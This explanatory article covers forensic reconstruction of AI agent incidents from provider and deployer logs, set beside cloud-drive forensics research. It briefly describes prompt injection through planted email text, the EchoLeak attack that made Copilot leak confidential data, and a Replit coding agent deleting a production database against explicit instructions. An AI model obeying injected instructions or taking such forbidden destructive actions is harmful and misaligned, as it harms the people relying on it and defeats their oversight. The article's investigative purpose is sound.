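# Reconstructing AI Incidents from Provider Records: Lessons from Cloud Forensics

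## What an investigator needs to know, and who holds the records

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights. Investigators reconstruct an incident by using saved records to work out what someone asked the system to do, what it did and what followed. Forensic examiners faced a similar problem with cloud storage about a decade ago, when they found that a phone or laptop held only part of what the service kept on its servers.

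Many AI systems now run as online services. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI (the provider) runs the model on its own servers, and another business (the deployer) may build a product on it. The product is often an agent, a system in which the model can repeatedly call tools until it finishes a task. Tools are other software that searches, runs commands, sends messages or moves money. When an agent does damage, the evidence may be in four places: the user's device, the deployer's systems, the provider's servers, and the system the agent acted on (the affected system).

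### The path of one request

A hypothetical joinery firm has built an agent that pays its suppliers. A clerk opens it in a browser and types a request to pay the October invoice from Denby Timber. The firm's software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the clerk never sees, such as "pay only suppliers on an approved list". It then sends the model the system prompt, the clerk's request and a description of each tool the model may call.

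The model's first output is a tool call requesting the invoice. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model doesn't run the tool itself. It outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, and the deployer's code carries out the operation and sends the result back with the conversation so far. For most tools, the provider therefore receives the tool's description, the arguments and whatever result the deployer returns, but not the code that ran. The exceptions are web search and a few other tools, which Anthropic runs on its own servers.

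With the invoice text in its input, the model generates some reasoning and then a second call to pay £8,400 to an account ending in 4471, although Denby Timber's real account ends in 2093. The firm's code passes the call to the bank, the bank's software returns "accepted", and the model writes a final answer telling the clerk that Denby Timber has been paid.

Each holder is in a position to record a different part of this.

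| Step | User's device | Deployer | Provider | Affected system (the bank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's message | If the app keeps a local copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden instructions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retrieved invoice | Only if the file is also there | Yes | The text that reached the model | No |
| Reasoning | A summary at most | A summary at most, plus an encrypted copy | Full text | No |
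| Tool call | Only if the app displays it | Yes | Yes | The instruction as it arrived |
| Tool result | Only if the app displays it | Yes | The version the deployer sent back | Yes, and what happened afterwards |
| Final answer | If the app keeps a local copy | Yes | Yes | No |

The reasoning row is the most lopsided. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, another developer guide, no setting returns the raw reasoning. A deployer can request a summary written by a different model, but Anthropic's current models return no reasoning text by default. The deployer also gets an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which its software has to send back unchanged as the conversation continues. The joinery firm could therefore have a complete record of the reasoning on its own disks and be unable to read it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and returns a summary only to developers who opt in.

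A deployer also may not have recorded every step it could have. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses *log* to cover the model's inputs and outputs, tool responses, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes, but a deployer's log may contain only the metadata. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of a common open standard for software logging, the input messages, output messages, system instructions and tool definitions are all opt-in. If the joinery firm had logged only the required and recommended fields, it could show that its software called a certain model and how many tokens (the units of text that models process) went in and out, but not what the messages said. Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, has a similar default. The telemetry that current versions export to a customer leaves out prompts, responses and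 tool inputs unless the customer switches them on.

The four holders are roles, and one party can fill two of them. With a consumer chatbot, the provider is usually also the deployer. With a coding agent that edits files on someone's laptop, the laptop is both the user's device and the affected system. The provider may still have a copy of the session records. Anthropic's *Compliance API*, which lets business customers retrieve records of their staff's activity, returns transcripts of some sessions that ran on users' own machines. A cloud platform can be a fifth party. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of transcripts for Cowork and its coding agent Claude Code, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, excluded sessions that customers ran through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms.

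Nobody in this arrangement has a clear duty to hold the whole trace. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems only "to the extent such logs are under their control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the logging and deployers configure it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them would be responsible for keeping their trails coherent.

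### Five questions

An investigator of the joinery payment, or of any other agent incident, has five things to find out:

1. Who used the system?
2. What did the model receive?
3. What did it produce and do?
4. What effect did that have outside?
5. Why did it happen?

For the first question, the provider's records can be quite specific. An entry in the activity feed that Anthropic offers business customers contains a user ID, an email address, an IP address, a description of the browser and a time. These details identify an account, but someone still has to establish who was using it. The affected system's records can be much vaguer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that when an agent acts on a user's behalf, the receiving service often logs the call as if the user had made it. The paper proposes credentials that carry separate identifiers for the person and the agent.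 Without such credentials, the joinery firm's bank might see only that the clerk's login had made a payment.

Now suppose the firm's log holds the clerk's login, the typed message, the payment call, the bank's reply and the final answer. An investigator can then answer the third question, because the log shows that the agent submitted £8,400 to the account ending in 4471 and then reported that it had paid Denby Timber.

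The fourth is still open, because "accepted" might mean that the money had moved or only that the bank had queued the instruction. An investigator would need the bank's ledger, and perhaps a second bank's, to find out whether the payment arrived, whether the bank recalled it in time and who withdrew it.

The fifth is also open, because the log is consistent with several explanations. Someone may have altered the invoice, or the firm's supplier list may have been out of date. An email in the same folder may have contained text telling any AI that read it to use a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the invoice may have had two account numbers on it and the model copied the wrong one. Saving the documents as well would help, though perhaps not enough. If the number ending in 4471 appears in both the invoice and an old email, the tool log still does not show which of them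 the agent relied on. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) examines this gap for automated transfers.

In a similar real case in July 2025, the AI coding assistant of Replit, a software development platform, deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Solozobov (2026) observes in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* that investigators can establish that the agent acted, but may be unable to establish who authorised the action, which policy applied to it, or what reasoning led to it.

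### What "complete enough" means

A log's completeness is therefore best judged against a specific question. A set of records is complete enough for a question if it contains every record needed to answer it, but the same set may lack many of the records needed to answer another.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for rules that a computer can check. Let $\pi$ be a rule and $F_\pi$ the set of fields needed to check it. An auditor who applies the rule to a log can find that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable from the log. If even one field in $F_\pi$ is missing from every step that could bear on the rule, the result is always undecidable, however many events the log contains. Say the joinery firm requires a manager's approval for payments above £5,000. If its log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot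 use it to establish whether the firm's agent broke that rule, even if it records every tool call perfectly.

Adding the field does not fully solve the problem, because an approval missing from the log could mean either that nobody approved the payment or that somebody did and the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase of a run to reveal gaps in the record, but they consider the measurement problem unsolved.

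A single action can raise several questions that need different evidence. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) distinguishes four that an auditor might ask about the same action and history: which policy the action was based on, where a particular value came from, how a failure spread, and how unsafe behaviour developed. For the payment, the system prompt is relevant to the first question and the invoice to the second.

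All of this assumes the records are genuine. Nian and colleagues grade logs on a four-step scale, from entries that someone could alter undetected to entries with digital signatures that an outsider can verify. A log at the bottom of the scale could contain every required field and still be of little use if the person who had access to it is a suspect.

### Causes, and the records that test them

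Of the five questions, "why" needs the widest range of records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, August 2025) offers a framework for answering it. The framework draws on aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes that may begin with an organisation's habits and finish with one person's slip. For AI agents, it groups these causes into three kinds of factor.

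System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They are the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools and its user. Contextual factors are specific to one use, and include an ambiguous task, a tool that is broken or has more access than it needs, and information that is missing, false or planted. Cognitive errors come last in the chain, closest to the harm. In these errors, the agent fails to notice an input, misinterprets it, chooses badly among possible actions, or carries out the chosen action wrongly. The term "cognitive error" describes visible flaws in behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues state that it does not imply a human-like mind.

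For the joinery payment, each kind of factor yields a hypothesis. The scaffolding may never have compared account numbers with the approved list, the invoice may have been forged, or the invoice may have been genuine and the model may have taken the number from the wrong line.

To test such hypotheses, investigators need three classes of information. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including filters and parsing code. System documentation and access covers the exact model version, the settings, the history of changes and, in serious cases, use of the model itself to re-run the incident. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, what errors arose, and what state the tool was in before, during and after. Activity logs don't contain all of the tool information. If an agent works through a browser, for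 example, its log may not show that the user agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

Ezell and colleagues list eighteen kinds of information and mark which factors each can help identify. They mark only five as relevant to cognitive errors: the reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, the log metadata, the system's settings, and access to the model. The last two are mainly for re-running the incident. Only the provider holds the full reasoning, and for a hosted model it also controls access to the exact version that ran, so an investigator without its help will struggle to say much about these errors. The markings seem too strict in counting external information, such as a retrieved document, as evidence of contextual factors alone, because nobody could show that the model misread the invoice without the invoice as the model received it.

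A readable reasoning trace would not establish why the model acted either. As Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes out does not always reflect the process that produced its action. An investigator can safely conclude from the trace that the model generated certain text before it acted. Re-running the incident with one input changed would be a better test of whether that text explains the action.

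Their worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Public information supports a guess at each level: the scaffolding let the malicious text through, an attacker could place that text in the inbox, and the model complied. It is not enough to establish whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as Copilot ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. They would also want documentation of Copilot's defences and the later patch, to judge whether the fix was adequate.

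Under the proposal, developers would not be expected to publish all this. Incident reports would include redacted logs, and developers would keep the full logs for an initial period in case investigators asked for them. In 2025, whether developers did this depended largely on their goodwill.

A year later, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to extend the list for incidents in which someone attacks an agent. It mainly adds what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task, the identity under which each tool call ran, and how much autonomy the agent was designed to have and how much it exercised at the time. Memory matters because the cause may be much older than the incident. A false account number for Denby Timber could have entered the agent's memory in August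 and had no effect until October, and even a complete transcript of the October session would not show how it got there.

### Misuse and unintended action

The payment call "pay £8,400 to the account ending in 4471" would look the same whether a clerk forged the invoice or an agent misread a genuine one, but an investigator would need different records in each case.

If a person misused the system, the important records are that person's account details, login history, messages over days or weeks, and money transfers. The model may have worked as its makers intended, so its version and settings matter mainly for explaining why its safeguards did not stop the request. If the system did something nobody wanted, the user's identity explains little, and the investigator needs the hidden instructions, the retrieved documents, the model's reasoning, the configuration and any approvals.

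Prompt injection is hard to classify. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, class it as unintentional harm because the business that deployed the agent meant no harm. Pustozerova and colleagues treat it as a security incident because the attacker intended harm, and they note that reports of security incidents need more information about the attacker. Their classification is more useful for choosing records, because the investigator has to trace both who sent the email containing the injected instructions and how the agent handled it.

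In the joinery case everyone knows whose agent it was, but someone defrauded or hacked by a stranger's agent usually doesn't know who is behind it. Chocron and colleagues point out that the victim sees what the agent did but not which account it ran under, while the provider sees the account and its model calls but not the agent's outside actions. To link the two, they propose a canary, which is distinctive content that an authorised body places where the agent will read it. The provider then searches its logs for that content within a narrow time window and finds the account. A random reference code is enough if the deployer is honest. A dishonest deployer could filter or paraphrase incoming text, so in those cases the canary is part of the substance of the content, which the agent can't discard without failing at its task.

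The method does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own hardware, and it works only while the agent is still active and reading. Once the agent has stopped, investigators have to go back to combining platform records, infrastructure logs, financial trails and legal process. Chocron and colleagues consider that adequate for a single incident but far too slow for the number of incidents they expect.

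## Cloud drives: what a device copy misses and the provider's interface returns

A cloud drive, such as Dropbox or Google Drive, stores a person's files on the provider's servers and copies some or all of them to that person's computers and phones. Examiners in the early 2010s knew that the servers held the better records. *Digital Forensic Investigation of Cloud Storage Services* (Chung, Park and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2012) said that a server's log would contain the history of a user's actions, but that providers were reluctant to release it because they wanted to protect their customers' privacy. The paper therefore relied on the user's devices, which an investigator could seize.

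### Inferring use from traces

In the device method, a researcher records the state of a clean computer, does one thing with the cloud service, such as uploading a file, and records the state again. Any difference, such as a new database row or a line in a log, is probably a trace of that action. After many repetitions, the researcher has a list of actions and their likely traces. An examiner with a seized computer can use this list to work back from a trace to an action, for example to infer from a database row that somebody probably uploaded a file.

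Chung and colleagues compiled such traces for Amazon S3, Dropbox, Evernote and Google Docs on Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android. On Windows, Dropbox kept one database with the account's email address and the names of the five files the user had most recently changed. A second database held the names, server paths and modification times of synced files. On an iPhone, Evernote numbered its notes in sequence, so a missing number meant a deleted note. If someone edited a Google Docs document in Internet Explorer, the browser's temporary files held only the document's first page.

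Quick and Choo similarly studied Dropbox, Google Drive and SkyDrive (now OneDrive), using Windows 7 virtual machines and an iPhone 3G. According to the review in *Recovering Residual Forensic Data from Smartphone Interactions with Cloud Storage Providers* (Grispos, Glisson and Storer, 2015), the virtual machines yielded usernames, passwords, lists of filenames, file contents and access times. The iPhone yielded usernames and the names of viewed files, but not their contents. *Dropbox Analysis*, a book chapter on the Dropbox experiments, also lists captured network traffic and the computer's memory as possible sources.

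Quick and Choo also checked whether storing a file in a cloud drive alters it. They compared cryptographic hashes, short values computed from a file's contents that change if even one byte changes. The hashes stayed the same through upload, storage and download, so the contents were intact, but the timestamps changed. The "created" and "last accessed" times on a downloaded copy could reflect the last time the drive's software handled the file, so the creation date on that copy may be the date of the download. *A forensically robust method for acquisition of iCloud data* (2014) cites Quick and Choo's result as evidence that such timestamps are unreliable.

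Chung and colleagues demonstrated their procedure on an invented case. A company's design document, "A_design.pdf", has reached a competitor, and the investigator seizes a Windows computer and an Android phone from the main suspect, Mr K. The document isn't on the computer, but Dropbox's database there lists five recent files with random names. After getting a warrant, the investigator copies that database to another computer, where Dropbox opens Mr K's account without his password. The account contains "abc.pdf", whose contents match the stolen design. The phone's Dropbox log records a download of "abc.pdf" to the phone's memory card.

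The devices supplied much of the evidence in this case, but the investigator identified the design by looking inside the account. Chung and colleagues conclude that Mr K leaked the file, but the records don't fully support this. The records place the design in his Dropbox account and on his phone, but none of them shows him giving it to the competitor.

### Three gaps in a device copy

Roussev, Barreto and Ahmed (2016), in *Forensic Acquisition of Cloud Drives*, argued that copying the device, which they called "acquisition-by-proxy", has a flaw that better technique cannot fix. The authoritative copy of a cloud drive is on the provider's servers, and the device holds only a cache of what the drive's software has fetched so far. Even a perfect copy of the device therefore leaves out anything the software has not fetched.

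One gap is partial replication, meaning the device may hold only some of the files. In 2016, Google Drive already offered up to 30 terabytes of storage, far more than most laptops could hold. Roussev and colleagues expected that most users would soon have no device with a complete copy.

Grispos and colleagues had measured this gap on phones. They put the same 20 images, recordings, videos and documents into accounts on Dropbox, Box, SugarSync and Syncplicity, and connected to the accounts from an iPhone 3G and two Android phones. They viewed five files, viewed five and saved them for offline use, viewed five and then deleted them, and left five unopened. Then they copied the phones' memory and searched it.

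The researchers recovered between 0 and 15 of the 20 files, depending on the app and what they had done with the phone. They never recovered an unopened file, apart from a thumbnail of the one unopened photo. They recovered 14 files from Syncplicity on the iPhone, but none after clearing the app's cache. Box's Android app yielded 15 files in version 1.6.7 and at most six in version 2.0.2, so an examiner who relied on tests of the older version would have badly misjudged the newer one.

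A partial copy is less dangerous if the examiner knows what is missing. Sometimes the examiner can find out, although Roussev and colleagues describe the gaps as unknown. Box's records on all three phones listed all 20 files, even though most of the files themselves were missing from some of the phones. Grispos and colleagues suggest that such a list could help an investigator justify a warrant for the rest. Dropbox's database on the iPhone was less helpful. After the researchers cleared the cache, it listed only the five files saved for offline use.

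Most cloud drives also keep earlier versions of each file, for anywhere from 30 days to indefinitely, depending on the service and subscription. A device rarely has more than the latest version. There are exceptions, such as Evernote's Windows software, which stored a picture of each note every time it synced, but an examiner can't count on them.

Suppose the joinery firm keeps five versions of each of 1,000 files on a cloud drive, and the clerk's laptop syncs only the latest version of 200 of those files. The laptop then holds 200 of the drive's 5,000 versions, or 4%.

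Those 200 may be enough if the question concerns the current text of one synced file. But suppose someone changed Denby Timber's account number in the approved supplier list on Monday to the one ending in 4471, and the agent paid the invoice on Tuesday. On Wednesday the same person changed the number back. The laptop has Wednesday's list, with the correct number. The examiner has no reason to suspect the list, apart from a modification date that may mean nothing, and could easily blame the model for an error it did not make.

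The last gap is cloud-native artifacts, which exist only inside an online service. For a Google Docs document, the Google Drive folder on the user's computer holds only a link. Someone who seizes the laptop gets a web address, which Roussev and colleagues call "borderline useless" without the document.

They also had two practical complaints. Nobody can work out everything a program does by watching it from outside, so the dictionary of traces is always incomplete. And each update to the program may make part of the dictionary wrong, as the change in the Box app illustrates, so researchers have to keep repeating the work for every service and version.

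### How kumodd collects a drive

They instead requested the data directly from the provider's servers, using the application programming interface (API) that each provider documents for outside developers. An API is a fixed set of requests that software can send to a service, such as "list the files in this folder" or "return this version of this file". They built a tool called kumodd to do this for Google Drive, Dropbox, OneDrive and Box. Its core supports all four services in under 1,600 lines of code, and they estimated that an experienced programmer could add another similar service in a day or two.

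Before collecting anything, kumodd needs permission to access the account. All four services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password with the program. The tool produces a link to the provider's login page, where the investigator signs in with the account holder's username and password and approves the access. The service then returns a code, which the investigator pastes into the tool. The tool saves the resulting access token so that later runs don't need another login.

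Collection then has three stages:

1. **Discovery.** The tool requests a list of everything in the drive. For each file it shows an identifier, the path, the number of revisions and, where the provider supplies one, a hash. It writes fuller details to a spreadsheet file.
2. **Selection.** The investigator narrows the list by file type, or edits the spreadsheet to leave only the files that matter.
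3. **Download.** The tool fetches the selected files, recreates the drive's folders on the investigator's computer and logs what it has collected. It saves every revision as a separate file with the revision's date and time at the start of its name.

Examiners of seized disks usually copy everything and filter afterwards. Roussev and colleagues select files before downloading them, because an account can be enormous and the connection to it may be a hundred times slower than a local disk. In the joinery case, the investigator could request only spreadsheets and receive five dated copies of the supplier list, including the one with the false account number.

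For Google Docs, kumodd requests a PDF of each document's current version. The PDF is a big improvement on a link, but it leaves out the log of edits from which Google builds the document.

### The tests, and what they leave open

To test kumodd, its developers opened accounts on all four services, put known files in them and used each service's website to create revisions. They also created Google Docs documents on Google Drive. They then collected everything with kumodd and compared hashes. They report that they obtained all the revisions, along with snapshots of the cloud-only documents.

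The researchers tested the tool on accounts they had filled themselves, so they could check whether it retrieved what they had put in without damaging it. This doesn't establish that the interface would return everything in a stranger's account, where nobody has an independent list to check against. The test also didn't involve a suspect who had deleted files or tried to hide them.

Even the result for revisions is puzzling. *API-Based Acquisition of Evidence from Cloud Storage Providers* (Barreto, 2015), a master's thesis on the same tool, reports that OneDrive's interface offered no way to get older revisions, although Microsoft was known to store them. The 2016 paper doesn't mention this. Microsoft may have added the feature in the intervening months, or "all the revisions" may mean all those that the interface listed. In the second case, the tool could have passed the test without retrieving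 older versions that Microsoft still stored.

The speed test used 1,024 files of 1 MiB each, filled with random data so that compression could not inflate the measured speeds. The researchers downloaded all 1 GiB from each service to rented Amazon servers in California at 10 a.m. each day for seven days.

A download took 17 minutes 46 seconds on average, or about 0.98 MB/s. Dropbox was the fastest at 17 minutes, and Box was the slowest at 18 minutes 22 seconds.

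At the average speed, a full 15 GB account would take a little over four hours and a full 30 TB account nearly a year. Roussev and colleagues had seen similar speeds on their campus network and suspected the providers were limiting free accounts. If so, paid accounts might be faster. Because every file was the same small size, the test also can't distinguish a cap on speed from a fixed delay for each request. Roussev and colleagues proposed that investigators of very large accounts eventually run their tools inside the provider's data centre.

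### How complete is an interface copy?

Roussev and colleagues claim that only the interface can guarantee a complete copy. The interface's copy is clearly more complete than a laptop's cache, but it includes only what the provider has chosen to expose, and the provider may hold much more.

In 2016, for example, Dropbox's interface did not return a cryptographic hash of a file's contents, only a short revision code that Dropbox computed by an undisclosed method. Yet Roussev and colleagues note that as of 2011 Dropbox was internally hashing every 4 MiB block of its users' files to avoid storing duplicates. Those hashes would have helped an examiner, but Dropbox did not provide them, much as AI providers keep a model's full reasoning and return at most a summary.

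The missing hash would matter more in a real case than it did in the test. The researchers had the original files and could compute hashes on both sides. An investigator has only the download and cannot check that it matches the server's copy without a hash from the provider. Barreto found that Google supplied no hashes for Google Docs documents either. Even when a provider supplies a hash, a match shows that the file arrived intact but not that the interface listed every file.

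Access is another constraint, because Kumodd needs the account holder's credentials. Barreto accepts that examiners without them have to fall back on the device. Under the procedure that Chung and colleagues set out, an investigator who finds a suspect's login details must still get a warrant, because evidence from an unauthorised login would not be valid. If the investigator has only a username and the servers are abroad, the request for the files has to go through international legal assistance, which is so slow that the suspect could delete them first.

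The objection that Roussev and colleagues took most seriously was that a provider's interface gives only a logical copy, which contains the files as the system presents them. Forensic examiners have long preferred a physical copy, which reproduces every block of a storage medium, because it can include deleted data and things that a skilled user has hidden. Grispos and colleagues, for example, recovered deleted files from the Android phones' memory cards, including some that had disappeared from view when they cleared an app's cache. An interface gives examiners no comparable underlying storage to search.

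Roussev and colleagues replied that even disk copies are increasingly not truly physical. A modern solid-state drive constantly moves data around internally, so software that requests a block receives the drive's own presentation of its contents. For cloud drives, they argued that the software on the user's device gets its data through the same interface, which makes the interface the "lowest available level of abstraction". A year later, in *The Acquisition and Analysis of Evidence From Cloud and Internet of Things*, Roussev (2017) urged the field to stop treating physical copies as the gold standard and to collect from the authoritative source instead.

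This is a good reason to prefer the provider's interface to an image of the laptop. It is a weaker guide to what else the provider has, because "lowest available" means available to an outsider. The provider can go lower, to its own databases, backups and server logs.

An investigator can also ask the provider to make the copy, but then has to trust the result. Grispos and colleagues cite Dykstra and Sherman, who studied Amazon's rented servers and noted that Amazon gave no checksum with the disk images it produced on request, so the recipient could not confirm that the image matched the original.

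### Nextcloud: phone, server and interface together

Outsiders can't see the data behind a commercial provider's interface. Nextcloud is cloud-drive software that people can run on their own servers, so researchers can compare what the server holds with what the interface returns. *What's Next, Cloud?* (Külper, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) examined the Android app on a virtual phone with fully readable internal storage, a personal server that one user had been syncing with for more than four years, and the interface between them.

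| Record | Phone | Server | Public interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of files | Only what the user's browsing has loaded | Yes | Yes |
| File contents | Only downloaded files | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier versions | No | Until clean-up | Until clean-up |
| Files in the trash | No | Until clean-up | Until clean-up |
| History of actions on a file | No; the app fetches it when needed | Until clean-up | Yes, even after the file leaves the trash |
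| Other devices on the account | No | Yes | No |
| Time each file last synced | Yes | Only by inference | Only by inference |

Most of the table supports Roussev and colleagues. The phone's list of files was incomplete because the app adds entries only as the user browses the folders. The phone also had no earlier versions of the files.

The last row doesn't fit their account so well. The app does most of the syncing, so the phone recorded when it last synced each file, and the server did not. The phone also stored each upload's source folder and finish time, and where it saved each download. Details of an account's files could remain for a while after the user removed the account from the app. A full download of the account will not show whether a file was ever on a particular phone, but the phone itself might. Mr K's case depended on a record of this kind.

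If someone uses another device to delete a file from the cloud drive, its entry can remain in the phone's database until the user next opens the file's folder, when the app refreshes the list and removes the entry. An examiner who browses the app before copying the database may therefore destroy evidence.

Nextcloud's public interface does not return the server's list of devices and browsers that have logged in, which also records when each was last active. This list helps an investigator attribute an action to one device rather than another. The website displays it, so Külper and colleagues wrote code that sends the same requests as the website. At least for Nextcloud, this weakens the claim that the official interface is the lowest level an outsider can reach.

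Using an interface can also disturb the evidence. Külper and colleagues warn that requests may change records on the server, create new log entries or alert an administrator, which matters if investigators later seize the server. Their tool downloads deleted files directly from the trash because restoring them first would alter the drive. The tool can also cut off other devices to stop a suspect from deleting data during the collection, but this visible change could alert the suspect.

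The tool can log in with an app password that Nextcloud issues to each phone and the phone stores. The device also provided access in the older studies. Chung and colleagues got into a Dropbox account with a copied database, and Grispos and colleagues found a Box token that let them download files missing from the phone. An examiner will therefore often need the device to reach the account, and will still need a warrant before using what is on the device.

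Külper and colleagues also add a monitoring stage to the usual forensic procedure. After the first collection, the investigator keeps watching the account and collects data again at intervals or when something changes, such as a login from an unknown device or a burst of deletions. They acknowledge that the law or a lack of time may prevent this, and they have not yet tried the procedure on real cases. They studied only one product and a server with a single user, and they excluded the operating system's and web server's logs.

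### Preparing the records in advance

Investigators cannot get records from a device image or the provider's interface if nobody kept them. When Chung and colleagues tested Amazon S3, it logged actions on stored files only if the customer had turned logging on. Nextcloud deletes old versions and activity records according to its retention settings.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now treats this as a matter for the people who design and run cloud systems. NIST (2024) defines forensic readiness as the ability to collect evidence quickly, effectively and at minimal cost by dealing with known obstacles beforehand. *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* (Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2024) provides a method for achieving this. It builds on an earlier NIST catalogue of obstacles to cloud forensics, which number 65 according to Roussev and colleagues.

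An organisation takes a standard list of the functions in a cloud system and asks, for each function and each obstacle, whether the obstacle would hinder an investigation if attackers broke into that part of the system or criminals misused it. Where it would, the organisation looks for at least a partial remedy. Herman and colleagues describe their completed version as a starting point that each organisation should adapt.

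For the joinery firm, one such check would be to find out how long its cloud drive keeps old versions. Barreto found in 2015 that a free Box account kept them for 30 days. If the firm had used such an account and noticed the missing payment six weeks later, kumodd could no longer have retrieved Tuesday's supplier list.

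## Google Docs and Amazon Alexa: records outside the official interface

Each Google Docs document had a link on the user's computer, and kumodd could collect a PDF of it through the official interface. Google also kept a log of every edit since the document was created. Roussev and McCulley (2016) examined this log in *Forensic analysis of cloud-native artifacts*.

The temporary files that Chung and colleagues found in Internet Explorer disappeared when the user closed the browser. Investigators still have trouble with linked documents. *The Cloud Attachment Problem*, a May 2026 Forensic Focus article, points out that a standard email export captures a linked document's address but not necessarily the document, which may since have changed or disappeared.

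### How the editing log works

In 2010 Google rebuilt Docs so that several people could type in one document at once. To keep everyone's screens in sync, each person's browser sends small changes to the server, as often as every 150 milliseconds during fast typing. In *Forensic Analysis of G Suite Collaborative Protocols*, a master's thesis that extended the earlier work, McCulley (2017) reports that most of these changes add or delete one to three characters. The server merges everyone's changes into one sequence and passes them on to the other browsers.

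Each log entry contains an action, such as inserting text at a certain position. It also has the time, the author's Google account ID, the revision number, a session ID and a count of revisions within that session. A new session starts each time someone opens the document. The server adds the time, so a wrong clock on the user's computer should not affect it.

Google doesn't need to store a full copy of the document for every revision, because it can rebuild any past state by replaying the log. To show revision $y$, the editor can take a snapshot of an earlier revision $x$ and apply the next $y - x$ entries in order. Roussev and McCulley's smallest example is a document containing only the words "Test document". The server returned a snapshot of its earlier state, "Test docum", and one log entry that inserted "ent". An AI session can't be replayed like this, because a model may generate different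 output from the same input.

The log also records deletions, so replaying it recovers text that a user removed. In one of McCulley's tests of Google Slides, a presentation app, a user typed "Addin", pressed backspace twice and typed "ed". A PDF of the slide would contain only "Added", but the log had nine entries, including both deletions. When a user restores an old version of a document, Google appends a "revert" entry containing that version, and an examiner can still replay the log to the moment before the restoration.

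The log records what the server accepted, which can differ briefly from what was on someone's screen. McCulley illustrates the merging with two people, Alice and Bob, who edit the phrase "OT preserve intent" at the same time. Alice inserts an "s" at position 11 to make "preserves", while Bob inserts "can " at position 3. Bob's insertion shifts the later text by four characters, so his browser has to move Alice's "s" to position 15 to avoid producing "OT can presserve intent". Both end up with "OT can preserves intent". But if the server processed Alice's edit first, the log never contains "OT can preserve intent", the version Bob briefly saw. This would rarely matter, except perhaps in a dispute about what someone had read before approving a document.

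### What the official interface left out

The official interface returned only "major" revisions, the same ones Google showed to users. One of Roussev and McCulley's working documents had over 5,100 incremental revisions but only six major ones. Another had 27 major revisions out of fewer than 1,000. Roussev and McCulley could not establish what made Google create a major revision, though big style changes and the time since the last edit both seemed to be factors.

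Google now acknowledges some of this gap. Its developer reference page *Method: revisions.list* warns that the official list may omit older revisions of frequently edited documents, and that the history shown in the editor may be more complete. Another passage of Google's documentation, quoted on the developer blog hawksey.info, says that Google may merge revisions, so the list might not show every change.

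Google's spreadsheets were harder to reconstruct. In 2016, Roussev and McCulley could retrieve earlier versions only as finished web pages, which showed the cells' values but not their formulas. A year later, McCulley sent the spreadsheet service the same kind of request that had worked for documents and received an editing log that included the formulas. Google Forms, the survey app, also had a log, although the app offered users no earlier versions. An examiner who relied only on the 2016 results would have wrongly concluded that these records were unavailable.

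Suppose the joinery firm keeps its approved supplier list in a Google spreadsheet. At 10:00 someone changes Denby Timber's account number to the one ending in 4471, at 10:10 the agent reads the list and pays the invoice, and at 10:20 the same person changes the number back. Google might not create a major revision in those 20 minutes, in which case the official versions before and after would be identical. The editing log would contain both changes, each with a time and the editor's account ID. Comparing those times with the time of the agent's tool call in the firm's own log would show which number was in the list when the agent read it.

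The editing log had gaps of its own, some of which the official interface could fill. In Google Docs, the two compared as follows:

| Record | Official interface | Editing log |
|---|---|---|
| Text at a past moment | Only at major revisions | At any revision |
| Suggested edits that someone later accepted or rejected | No | Yes |
| Text of current and resolved comments | Yes | No, only a marker for the comment's place |
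| Text of deleted comments | No | No |
| Author and times of deleted comments | Yes | No |

The comments could be important evidence. If a manager had approved the new account number in a comment, an examiner with only the log would see that a comment existed but not what the manager wrote. If the manager had since deleted the comment, the official interface would provide the manager's name, the creation and deletion times, and the passage the comment referred to, but not the text of the approval.

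Pictures removed from a document remained available longer than most users would expect. McCulley removed two new photographs from a document and could still download them over a month later, because an older revision referred to them. When he deleted an entire document, its pictures disappeared after about an hour.

Roussev and McCulley considered it practically impossible for a user to spoil the log, since every change only adds to it. They argued that an investigator could safely open the document in editing mode if other software blocked requests to delete it. According to Google's current developer guide, *Manage file revisions*, users can't delete individual revisions of a Google Docs document, which supports part of this view. But they can copy the document, which starts a new log from the current text, and then delete the original, so they keep a working document and get rid of its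 history.

### How outsiders found the log

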